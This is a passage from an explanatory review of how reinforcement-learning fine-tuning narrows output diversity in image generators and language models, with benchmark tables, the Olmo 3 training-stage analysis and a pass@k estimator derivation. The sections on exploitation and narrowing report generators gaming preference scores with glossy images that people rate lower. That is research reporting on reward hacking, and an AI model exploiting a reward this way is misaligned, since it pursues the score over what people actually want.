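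Some apparent forgetting may be a formatting problem. In the same evaluation, Vision-R1 scored exactly zero on AI2D, a multiple-choice benchmark about diagrams, where its base model scored 67.6. Random guessing would do better than zero, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise the model's answers. The base models have this problem too. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 6% on a multiple-choice science test before training and 65% after training on an equal mix of data, which is too large a gain to come from new scientific knowledge alone.

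Reinforcement learning on visual problems can also weaken a model's text-only reasoning. *LMM-R1* (2025) reports this effect in a 3-billion-parameter model, although the training improved its results on visual benchmarks. After 120 steps, the model's responses to visual problems were much shorter and mostly just identified what was in the picture, but its answers were as accurate as before.

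## Narrowing in image generators

Text-to-image generators produce pictures from written prompts. Developers fine-tune these generators with versions of GRPO. In the experiments below, ordinary training removed about half of the measured variety.

### From noise to a picture

Diffusion and flow models treat a picture as a long list of numbers, usually a compressed version that a decoder turns back into pixels. To train a flow model, developers mix a real picture $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$:

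$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the picture. If the value at one position is 0.2 in the noise and 0.8 in the picture, it is 0.5 in the halfway mixture, and the right prediction is 0.6. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and follows its predictions in small steps, often 10 to 50. Diffusion models learn to predict the noise instead and remove it gradually.

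A flow model normally uses no randomness after the starting noise, but GRPO needs to know how probable each step was. According to Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, the first method to solve this for visual generation was Flow-GRPO. It adds fresh noise at every step and corrects the direction so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same. Each step then becomes a random draw:

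$$x_{\text{next}} = \mu_\theta(x,t,c) + s_t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the model's prediction for prompt $c$, $\varepsilon$ is standard random noise and $s_t$ is its size, which follows a fixed schedule.

For each prompt, the trainer generates a group of images, scores each finished image, and shifts the model's predictions towards the steps that produced the higher-scoring ones. As with text, every step in generating an image gets the same credit.

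### A score without right answers

Some image rewards apply fixed rules, as a mathematics checker does. GenEval tests whether the requested objects, counts, colours and positions appear, and Flow-GRPO raised one model's score on it from 63% to 95%. More often, the reward is a model trained to predict which images people prefer. PickScore, for example, was trained on the choices of users who wrote prompts and picked the image they preferred from each pair.

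A preference score rarely gives two images the same value, so GRPO nearly always favours some images in a group over others. Suppose four images of a cat score 0.50 and four score 0.52 because their lighting is warmer. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if four answers to a mathematics problem were wrong and four were right. Eight correct answers to that problem would produce no update, but training on a preference score keeps pushing the model towards warm lighting even when all eight images are good.

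Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the resulting competition between visual styles. If style $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the model's images and has an average score of $\bar r_k$, its share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average over all images. Styles with equal scores keep their proportions, but any lasting difference lets one take over. If two styles start at 50% each and score 0.52 and 0.50, the favoured one has 73% after 50 units of time and 98% after 200. The equation leaves out the extra push that common outputs get in the analysis by Sinha and colleagues. A weak KL penalty offers little protection, because even its optimum magnifies small score differences exponentially.

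The same style can also score highest on every prompt. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that HPS-v2.1, another preference score, gives higher scores to smooth, glossy images. In one example, a prompt for minimalism produced an oily, over-rendered picture that HPS-v2.1 scored highly and a person scored low. Two generators trained on this score drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. This is a loss of variety across prompts, as in template collapse.

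### Constant entropy

Policy entropy can't reveal any of this in a flow model. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, point out that the entropy of one step in $d$ dimensions is

$$H_t = \frac{d}{2}\log\left(2\pi e\, s_t^2\right)$$

Ignoring a constant for the step length, no term in the entropy depends on the model, because the noise schedule fixes $s_t$. Training changes only the predictions, so different starting noises can come to produce almost the same picture while the entropy stays the same.

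Tan and colleagues replace it with "perceptual entropy", which measures how far each random step moves the picture from the predicted one in the feature space of an image encoder. Their method, Perc-EC, adds a multiple of this quantity to the reward. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open flow model, on PickScore and then generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The Vendi score, the effective number of different images, uses features from DINO, a separate image encoder:

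| Training | PickScore | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 2.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.233 | 3.64 |
| Flow-GRPO with an ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 2.74 |
| Perc-EC, weight 0.05 | 0.240 | 4.10 |
| Perc-EC, weight 0.10 | 0.235 | 6.41 |

The ordinary bonus preserved no variety. The KL penalty recovered about a third of the lost variety but removed more than half of the gain in PickScore. At the higher weight, Perc-EC produced more variety than the untrained model and still kept half of the PickScore gain. Tan and colleagues saw the same narrowing in a video generator, where variation within each group fell as reward rose.

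### How DRIFT measures variety

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, compare more methods and use several measures of diversity. The title refers to a distribution with all its probability on one point. The main experiments trained Stable Diffusion v1.5, an older open diffusion model, on prompts for 45 common animals. The evaluation used 40 images for each of 40 prompts and these measures:

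- **DreamSim distance** is the average squared distance between the embeddings of two images for the same prompt. DreamSim is a network tuned to match human judgements of similarity.
- **Recall** is the share of the untrained model's images that the trained model still covers. The evaluator draws a sphere around each image from the trained model, just large enough to reach its tenth-nearest neighbour from the same model. An image from the untrained model counts as covered if it falls inside any sphere.
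- **The Vendi score** here must pool images from different prompts, because it exceeds 40 and cannot be larger than the number of images in the sample. It therefore mixes variety within prompts with variety between them. A model that drew one fixed picture per prompt would score 40 if those pictures had nothing in common.

The table shows results with PickScore as the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. CADS adds noise to the prompt's embedding while an untrained model generates images. Nabla-GFlowNet trains a model to sample images in proportion to a reweighted version of the original distribution. GARDO applies its KL penalty selectively.

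| Method | Reward | DreamSim distance | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.265 | 0.748 | 1.000 | 79.0 |
| Untrained model with CADS | 0.232 | 0.781 | 0.661 | 83.2 |
| GRPO | 0.593 | 0.380 | 0.199 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.415 | 0.295 | 43.7 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.557 | 0.419 | 0.296 | 44.2 |
| GARDO | 0.618 | 0.457 | 0.267 | 42.1 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.653 | 0.450 | 0.274 | 41.4 |
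| DRIFT | 0.919 | 0.570 | 0.297 | 44.9 |

GRPO more than doubled the reward and halved both the DreamSim distance and the Vendi score. Recall fell much further, but recall also falls when images move away from the original ones without becoming less varied. In the CADS row, recall was only 0.661, even though the images were more varied than the untrained model's on the other two measures.

The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, recovered about a sixth of the lost Vendi score but lowered the reward by 0.043. The same paper also tested another preference score and a newer generator. In the other three combinations of score and generator, however, the KL run ended with both a higher reward and a higher Vendi score than plain GRPO.

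### DRIFT's three changes

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* proposes DRIFT, a method that changes the prompts, the reward and the selection of training images. For a group of eight, it generates 16 images and trains on the eight that form the tightest cluster. Liu, Li and colleagues argue that this preserves variety by removing extreme scores, which would otherwise sharpen the distribution too quickly. But GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a narrower spread of scores does not by itself mean smaller advantages. Another possible explanation is that the trainer now compares similar-looking images, much as MUPO compares solutions with a similar approach, so images with different looks compete less directly.

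Selecting eight of the 16 images gave a DreamSim distance of 0.582 and a reward of 0.730, compared with 0.468 and 0.536 when the trainer used all 16, so generating the extra images does not explain the benefit. With selection, each epoch took 28% longer than training without the selection step.

DRIFT also adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training, mostly in the early steps. Finally, it rewards each image for its average DreamSim distance from the others in its group, with a cap to discourage bizarre outliers. The trainer computes a separate advantage for this bonus and adds half of it to the ordinary advantage. Used alone, the bonus raised the DreamSim distance by 50%, compared with 24% for the selection step and 9% for the prompt noise.

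The paper includes a proof that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the proof does not apply to the way the method uses the bonus. The bonus summed over all steps equals the finished image's distance from its group. An unusual image can therefore receive a higher total reward than a typical one with a slightly higher PickScore, which changes the optimal policy. If the optimal policy stayed the same, the bonus could not preserve variety in a fully trained model.

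DRIFT's advantage in diversity also depends on the measure. Its reward includes DreamSim distance, so it leads on that measure partly because it was trained on it. On recall and the Vendi score, it is barely ahead of GRPO with a KL penalty, and its Vendi score is 43% below the untrained model's. Its clearest gain is in PickScore, where it reached 0.919 while losing no more variety than the KL run. On a larger set of 100 prompts, Nabla-GFlowNet came close to DRIFT on recall, the Vendi score and the reward.

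### DiverseGRPO

Liu, Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse. One is that the reward, as in text models, scores each output separately. The other concerns timing. They generated images that shared the first part of their path and then separated, and found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. Those early steps determine the overall layout, yet the usual KL penalty is weakest there. At each step, the penalty is

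$$\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{2 s_t^2}$$

for a step of unit length. If the noise is five times as large early on as it is later, the same change in the prediction costs 25 times less.

*DiverseGRPO* removes the division by $s_t^2$, applies the penalty to the first four steps only and leaves the later steps free to improve detail. It also clusters each prompt's images by DreamSim distance. An image in a cluster of $n_k$ out of $N$ images earns a bonus proportional to

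$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_k}}$$

If 12 images fall into clusters of nine and three, the bonus is 1.15 for the common look and 2 for the rare one. A botched image may also form a small cluster and get a large bonus, so the method relies on the preference score to outweigh it.

The experiments compared it with Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, which the researchers left out because it slowed improvement in quality. ImageReward is a preference score that was not used in training:

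| Generator and training score | DreamSim distance | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 → 0.152 | 0.881 → 0.884 | 1.365 → 1.401 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 → 0.158 | 0.875 → 0.878 | 1.350 → 1.396 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 → 0.185 | 0.845 → 0.846 | 1.304 → 1.324 |

Diversity rose by 14–19% with no loss on either score, but the results don't include the untrained models, so they can't show how much variety was still missing.

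The retest in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* fills that gap, although it comes from the developers of a rival method. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, DiverseGRPO raised the DreamSim distance by 17% over GRPO, close to the 19% in the original experiment. The 17% increase recovered only about a quarter of what GRPO had lost. With HPSv2 as the reward, the distance rose by 5%, but the Vendi score fell from 33.8 to 31.5.

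### Exploitation or narrowing

A higher preference score with less variety can mean two things. The model may be exploiting the score with images that people like less, or it may be producing images that people do like, but fewer kinds of them. Two Flow-GRPO runs on FLUX.1-dev suggest that both happen. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained on HPS-v2.1, and Tan and colleagues trained on PickScore. Their test prompts and settings differed, so only the changes within each run are comparable:

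| Measure | Trained on HPS-v2.1 | Trained on PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.310 → 0.367 | 0.226 → 0.243 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.42 → 5.89 | 5.84 → 6.31 |
| ImageReward | 1.67 → 1.70 | 1.09 → 1.38 |
| Match between image and prompt (CLIP) | 0.315 → 0.283 | 0.388 → 0.396 |
| Variety | Style coverage 0.179 → 0.044 | Vendi score 5.14 → 2.82 |

Style coverage estimates how much of the range of styles in a large collection of paintings the model can reproduce. In the HPS-v2.1 run, the aesthetic score and the match with the prompt fell, and GenEval dropped from 0.663 to 0.517. These results point to exploitation as well as narrowing. But ImageReward rose slightly, so an evaluator who used it as the only outside check would have missed the problem.

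In the PickScore run, every outside measure of quality improved while the Vendi score nearly halved, which looks like narrowing without obvious exploitation. But several of those measures were trained on similar human choices and may share PickScore's biases, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent measures would.

If a biased score causes the narrowing, correcting the score should help. Chen, Hu and colleagues learned a fixed adjustment to the prompt's embedding inside HPS-v2.1 and then trained FLUX on the corrected score. Style coverage rose to 0.253, above the untrained model's 0.179, and GenEval was 0.636. But this run updated the generator for only 20 steps with a different algorithm, compared with 300 steps for Flow-GRPO, so the correction may not be the only cause of the improvement. In a fairer test, with the same correction in DanceGRPO, another GRPO method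 for images, the aesthetic score rose by 4.7% and the match with the prompt by 6.1%.

Tan and colleagues showed 20 volunteers unlabelled pairs of image sets, one from Perc-EC and one from Flow-GRPO. Of 100 judgements on diversity, 82 favoured Perc-EC and 8 favoured Flow-GRPO. On quality, 38 favoured Perc-EC and 43 favoured Flow-GRPO, with the rest undecided. The volunteers therefore noticed the added variety but saw little difference in quality. The study did not include the untrained model, so the results don't show whether training improved the images.

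Chen, Hu and colleagues asked twenty evaluators which of five models best showed the requested diversity. For lighting and colour, they chose the untrained model 26.7% of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For artistic style, the figures were 18.2% and 8.6%. The question covered both following the prompt and avoiding repetition, so a model could lose votes for failing at either.

The main results for DRIFT and DiverseGRPO use only automatic measures. DRIFT's evaluation of quality is especially limited because its reward figures come from the same preference score used in training. Its PickScore of 0.919 could reflect better pictures or more thorough exploitation of the score. DiverseGRPO's ImageReward scores make it less likely that its variety comes from bad images, but without a comparison to the untrained model, they don't show whether the baseline had lost good images or poor ones.

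Separating the two explanations requires measuring variety among acceptable images only. Stable Diffusion v1.5's Vendi score of 79.0 includes its failures, so the score would fall whether training removed malformed animals or good pictures. *T-DIG* (2026), a study of how to make sets of images vary in a way the user requests, has a suitable protocol. Raters scored sets of four images from 1 to 10 for variation and, separately, for how well they matched the prompt. One of the study's two win rates counted a set as better only if it was more varied and matched the prompt at least as well. An evaluator could apply the same rule to a generator's images from before and after reinforcement learning, adding a rating for image quality. If the sets from before reinforcement learning still won, training would have removed pictures that people wanted.

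## How much of the lost variety was worth keeping, and which training stage removes it

A model that stops making mistakes usually becomes less varied, because most problems have more wrong answers than right ones. A fall in diversity during training may therefore reflect fewer errors. Suppose a base model answers a question 16 times and gets eight answers right. On some scale of difference, any two correct answers are 0.1 apart, and any pair that includes a wrong answer is 0.3 apart, so the average over all pairs is about 0.25. If training makes all 16 answers correct and leaves the correct ones as varied as before, the average drops to 0.1, a 60% fall in measured diversity that comes entirely from removing errors.

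Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, make a similar case for open-ended questions. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version. On 434 controversial questions, the word overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, but the average answer also grew from 37 words to 412. GPT-4 tended to rate a base-model answer as unhelpful when it contained something the chat model's answer lacked. The chat model often presented both sides of a dispute in one reply, while the base model mostly picked a side. Someone who reads a single chat answer may therefore see more viewpoints, even though a set of chat answers looks more uniform.

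This defence applies only when one output can include the alternatives. An overview of a debate can, but a story or a computer program usually can't. The evidence also comes from one older model family, and GPT-4 judged both what was missing and whether it was useful.

### Variety among correct answers

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the objection by measuring diversity both over all outputs and over correct outputs only. They evaluated 13 checkpoints from the open model family Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. For each prompt, they sampled 16 outputs and measured the average distance between their embeddings.

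In the example above, none of the drop persists among correct answers. If training also moved the correct answers closer together, from 0.1 to 0.05, total diversity would fall by 0.20 and correct-only diversity by 0.05, so a quarter of the drop would persist. The table applies this calculation to six tasks with checkable answers. It compares the base model with the final Instruct model, one of the two fully trained versions. The last two columns give the share of the drop that persists, as Karouzos and colleagues report it and as calculated from the averages shown:

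| Task | Accuracy | Diversity, all outputs | Diversity, correct outputs | Share, as reported | Share, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format instructions) | 45% → 82% | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 83% | 91% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52% → 80% | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 57–64% | 65% |
| MATH algebra | 48% → 71% | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 57–64% | 70% |
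| MATH geometry | 23% → 43% | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 57–64% | 60% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 19% → 38% | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 18% → 81% | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | under 10% | 10% |

The objection that the lost variety wasn't worth keeping is largely right for HumanEval, where almost all of it came from programs that didn't work. The objection doesn't hold for IFEval, and in mathematics more than half of the drop in variety remained when only correct solutions were counted.

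The reported 38% for MBPP is doubtful. The averages imply 62% for the Instruct model and 65% for the other trained version, so 38% may be the share of variety lost rather than the share kept. Measures designed for code also point to substantial narrowing. Among correct MBPP programs, the distance between embeddings from a code model fell from 0.310 to 0.118, and a measure of structural difference fell from 0.927 to 0.693. But on HumanEval, the structural measure barely changed, from 0.590 to 0.593.

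The HumanEval result depends on very few correct base-model programs. Elsewhere in the paper, the base model solves only 14% of the problems within 16 attempts, which is inconsistent with an accuracy of 18%. More generally, each correct-only average covers only the problems on which a model had at least two correct outputs, so the base model's average covers a different set of problems and leaves out many that the trained models solve.

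The IFEval share may overstate the harm. IFEval's checker tests only format constraints, such as a minimum length, so a rambling reply can pass. If training replaced rambling replies with good ones, the lost variety would still count as narrowing among correct outputs.

The base model's correct answers on GSM8K were not very varied to begin with. Their Vendi score was 1.7, which means fewer than two effectively different solutions. Most scores for the fully trained models' correct answers fell between 1.3 and 1.6. The base model's correct answers were more varied on IFEval, where the score dropped from 3.2 to between 2.1 and 2.3 after full training.

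Variety among errors can also be useful. Suppose a model gives the right number 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong numbers. With enough samples, the right answer wins a majority vote, but it would lose if all the mistakes were the same wrong number. On MATH algebra, Karouzos and colleagues compared two models with about 49% accuracy, one of which had twice the diversity among its correct solutions. Voting added 15 points for the more varied model and 7 for the other. The larger gain more likely came from more scattered errors than from the varied correct solutions, which Karouzos and colleagues credit, because a vote counts only final answers.

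### Losses at each training stage

Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint after every training stage, so Karouzos and colleagues could see when the variety disappeared. Two of the three lineages go through supervised training, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning. DPO trains the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The reinforcement learning uses a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

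The Think lineage learns to reason before answering, from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct lineage answers directly and learns from a wider range of sources. The six RL-Zero models skip the first two stages and apply reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table shows changes in embedding diversity as percentages of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks:

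| Lineage | Supervised training | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The 38% loss in the Instruct row is a net figure. Instruct's supervised training started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and training on broader data then raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. Karouzos and colleagues blame the initial loss on narrow data from two teachers. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in format and content, and no run changed only the number of teachers. Both lineages ended up with about a third of the base model's diversity.

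Preference tuning removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Instruct had more left. Instruct lost 23 of its remaining 62 points (37%), while Think lost 4 of its remaining 38 (11%).

The theory of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar would not predict this pattern. In their idealised model, DPO pushes equally preferred responses towards equal probability, while GRPO preserves their relative probabilities, apart from sampling noise. But real preference data often ranks one acceptable response above another, so the two are not equally preferred. Making differently worded responses equally probable also adds little useful variety if they all mean the same thing.

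### How much to blame reinforcement learning

On average, the reinforcement learning stage changed diversity little in either lineage, and it slightly increased diversity in Think. This complicates the view that reinforcement learning is the main cause of narrowing. A developer who compares only the base model with the finished one could easily blame reinforcement learning for diversity lost during supervised training.

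But a small change at the last stage doesn't prove that reinforcement learning preserves variety. Both models had already lost most of their variety by then, and a different order of stages might have divided the losses differently. RL-Zero avoids this problem, but most of its runs produced little improvement that these tests could detect. The six models scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model. Retaining 93% of the diversity is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety if the model has barely changed.

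Two RL-Zero runs did improve accuracy a lot, but they had different effects on diversity. The run trained on format instructions raised IFEval accuracy from 45% to 60%, and diversity among its correct replies also rose, from 0.333 to 0.371, so better accuracy doesn't have to reduce variety. A longer run trained on programming raised single-attempt accuracy on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%. The embedding distance between its correct programs was 26% lower than the base model's, though their structural variety hardly changed.

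The clearest loss under reinforcement learning was on GSM8K in the Instruct lineage. Preference tuning had raised diversity, but reinforcement learning then removed 37% of the base model's level, or 45% of what remained after preference tuning. Accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. Diversity among correct solutions fell almost as sharply, from 0.137 to 0.074, so removing errors does not fully explain the loss. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the verifiable reward concentrated probability on the dominant correct strategy. Reinforcement learning removed 9% on algebra and added 2% on geometry, so its effect varied even within mathematics.

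The results are compatible with the loss of pass@k in runs that trained base models directly on mathematics. Those losses often appeared only after tens or hundreds of attempts, while Karouzos and colleagues took 16 samples. Training stages can also interact. In Aphale and Liu's experiments, prolonged supervised training led to a later collapse under reinforcement learning.

Earlier research linked the loss of variety more directly to the reinforcement learning stage. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model trained on people's preferences, produced better summaries than supervised training and held up better on the hardest unfamiliar instructions. But summaries of the same post became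 much less varied in wording and meaning, though their logical diversity hardly changed.

Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike. This did not happen when Kirk and colleagues used the same reward model only to pick the best of 16 outputs from the supervised model, so the reward model alone doesn't explain it. Strengthening the KL penalty reduced variety among summaries of the same post even further. Kirk and colleagues used the supervised model as their baseline, so they could not show how much variety supervised training had already removed.

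How much diversity each training stage removes varies between model generations. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series. They measured how hard the last response in a set still was for a separate base model to predict when given the others. They weighted this by how plausible each response was on its own, so that random text would not score well. Diversity fell at every stage, including the final one, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

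*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the overall narrowing with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, and reports that turning a base model into an assistant typically reduces this number by a factor of two to five. The total loss is easier to establish than any one stage's share of it, and the percentages for Olmo 3 come from one model family at one size.

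### New wording, same meaning

Olmo 3 mainly lost variety in meaning. The average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, while the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Variety in wording often stayed level or increased. On creative writing, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in Think, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only distinct phrases would therefore have made the stories seem more varied.

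Some of that rise may come from better writing rather than richer vocabulary, because a base model that repeats itself within a story also scores low on distinct word sequences. Consistent with this, the base model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.36 when it was sampled at a temperature of 1.0 instead of the 0.6 used in the main tests.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the uniform answers. They gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer immediately. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped from 93% to 75%, but diversity stayed at 0.05. Diversity recovered little on most other tasks and fell further on geometry and HumanEval. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that changing the output format can't undo it.

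Their claim that diversity never recovers is too strong, because it rose considerably on all three summarisation tasks. Quality fell at the same time, as shown by how often a judge model preferred the summary to a reference:

| Summarisation task | Base diversity | Think diversity | Think without reasoning | Win rate with → without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% → 13% |
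| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% → 50% |
| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% → 74% |

Much of the recovered variety probably consisted of worse summaries, as the original objection would predict.

Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning text before comparing outputs, so their results don't show how much variety remained in the reasoning. A Think model could try three methods, present the same one in every answer, and still count as uniform.

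### Where variety matters

Someone who wants one correct number or one good summary loses little when a model's answers become less varied. On GSM8K, a single answer from the Think model was right 93% of the time, while a majority vote over 16 answers from the more varied base model was right only 80% of the time.

Variety is more valuable when a system can make many attempts and check the results, as in programming or searching for a proof. Despite their narrower range of answers, the trained Olmo models still solved more algebra and geometry problems than the base model when given 16 attempts. But the best model can depend on the number of attempts. On HumanEval, Think beat Instruct on the first attempt, 87.7% to 81.2%, but Instruct was ahead after 16, 98.2% to 95.7%.

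Kirk and colleagues also mention red-teaming, in which a model generates attacks to expose another system's weaknesses. Variety matters there because a hundred versions of the same attack are not much more useful than one. The researchers suggest that a model with supervised training alone may be preferable for work that needs a wide range of outputs.

Quality and variety conflict most sharply in creative writing. Stories from the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model's in over 97% of the judge model's comparisons, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell by about 63%, from 6.9 to 2.6. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. Most of the change had happened by the end of Instruct's supervised training, when the model won 93% of comparisons and the effective number of different stories was 3.2.

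Comparing two individual stories can't reveal this loss. One reader gets a better story, but a thousand people who give the model the same prompt get variations on a few ideas. The correct-only calculation doesn't apply without a standard for an acceptable story, so the base model's score of 6.9 may reflect many stories that no one would want.

On contested questions, low diversity is harder to interpret. Think and Instruct each kept 22% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a test of responses to value-laden topics. A low score is harmless if every answer fairly presents several views, as Lake and colleagues found with Llama 2, but not if every answer takes the same side. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't show which perspectives have disappeared.

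Losing a perspective from a model's default answers does little harm if users can still ask for it, but training can also make the model worse at giving it on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options to train models from three families to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side by default, even on topics outside the training data. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the opposite perspective when told to. This decline occurred with supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning, and was greater with a weaker KL penalty.

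In most failures, the models could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the requested view. They seldom refused outright. Training them only to recognise the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left their default preference mostly unchanged, so a developer can keep a narrow default without giving up the alternatives. Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training data, so their experiments don't show how often the problem occurs in commercial models, which learn from many sources and objectives.

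## How an evaluator should check a run whose reward is rising

An evaluator should compare checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run with the exact model the run started from, to avoid blaming the run for variety lost in supervised training. Samples from the original pretrained model also help show how much variety the earlier stages had already removed.

### The procedure

The first three steps have to happen before or during training, because an evaluator can't easily make up for them afterwards.

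1. Keep a frozen copy of the starting model. One large set of samples from it will serve for every run that begins there.
2. Set aside problems that the run will never train on. These should include new problems from the training source, variants that need a different method, and some tasks from other areas to detect forgetting. Check them against the data from earlier training stages as well. Karouzos and colleagues found overlaps of 7–30% between Olmo 3's post-training data and six of their 15 benchmarks, including HumanEval and IFEval.
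3. Save checkpoints throughout the run. Zhou saved them at steps 100, 300, 600 and 1,000. Use one part of the held-out set to choose a checkpoint and another to report its score, since the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.
4. Sample many outputs per problem from the starting model and from each checkpoint, with the same prompt, temperature, length limit and answer checker.
5. Report pass@k at several values of k, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and list the problems gained and lost.
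6. Measure variety among correct outputs only, on problems that both models solve several times.
7. Test input dependence by checking how often the reasoning can be matched to its own prompt.
8. Read 50 accepted outputs picked at random, plus some rare successes on hard problems. If all 50 are sound, the true share of unsound ones among accepted outputs is probably below 6%.

Testing two models at the same temperature doesn't always give a fair comparison, because that temperature may suit one better than the other. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that a 679-million-parameter programming model did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.8 with 100 attempts. A higher temperature makes answers more varied, which helps more when the model has more attempts. An evaluator can try several temperatures on a small set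 of problems, then report results both at a shared temperature and at each model's best temperature.

The evaluator should measure variety on the same number of correct outputs from each model, because a Vendi score cannot exceed the number of outputs. Four from each model is workable. The evaluator can recognise solutions that share a method the way *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) did, by giving a judge model two programs, with a summary of the idea behind each, and asking whether the ideas are the same. With four outputs, the judge compares six pairs per problem. The evaluator should also label a few dozen pairs by hand to see how often the judge is right.

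### Estimating pass@k

Suppose a model has produced $n$ outputs for a problem and $c$ of them are correct. Now pick $k$ of the outputs at random, without picking any of them twice. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible selections, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only wrong outputs. The chance that a selection includes at least one correct output is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

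With 16 outputs, two of them correct, and $k=8$, there are 12,870 selections, of which 3,003 contain no correct output. The estimate is 0.767.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated experiments. If the true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, every selection of $k$ outputs has probability $(1-p)^k$ of containing no correct output. The fraction in the formula is the share of selections with no correct output, so its expected value is also $(1-p)^k$. The expected value of the estimate is therefore $1-(1-p)^k$, which is the true pass@k.

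Putting the observed rate $c/n$ into that last expression gives an estimate that is too low on average. In the example, it gives $1-(14/16)^8 = 0.656$, which is 11 points lower. This calculation amounts to picking outputs with replacement, so the same wrong output can use up several of the eight attempts. The bias arises because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, so underestimating $p$ raises the estimated chance of failure by more than overestimating $p$ by the same amount lowers it.

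For large samples, the binomial coefficients are too big for ordinary computer arithmetic. Chen and colleagues avoid this by simplifying the ratio and multiplying it out one term at a time:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

In the example, this is $\frac{7}{15}\times\frac{8}{16} = 0.233$.

The formula requires at least $k$ outputs and independent attempts. Attempts are not independent when a search method generates them together. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* acknowledges that this may slightly bias its figures.

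### Sample size and confidence intervals

An estimate of pass@k is noisy when $n$ is close to $k$. When the two are equal, each problem contributes either 0 or 1, depending on whether the model solved it at all. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the largest possible 95% margin of error from sampling and recommends two to four times as many outputs as $k$. The table gives its figures for $n=128$ and $k=32$, next to the same worst case when $n$ equals $k$:

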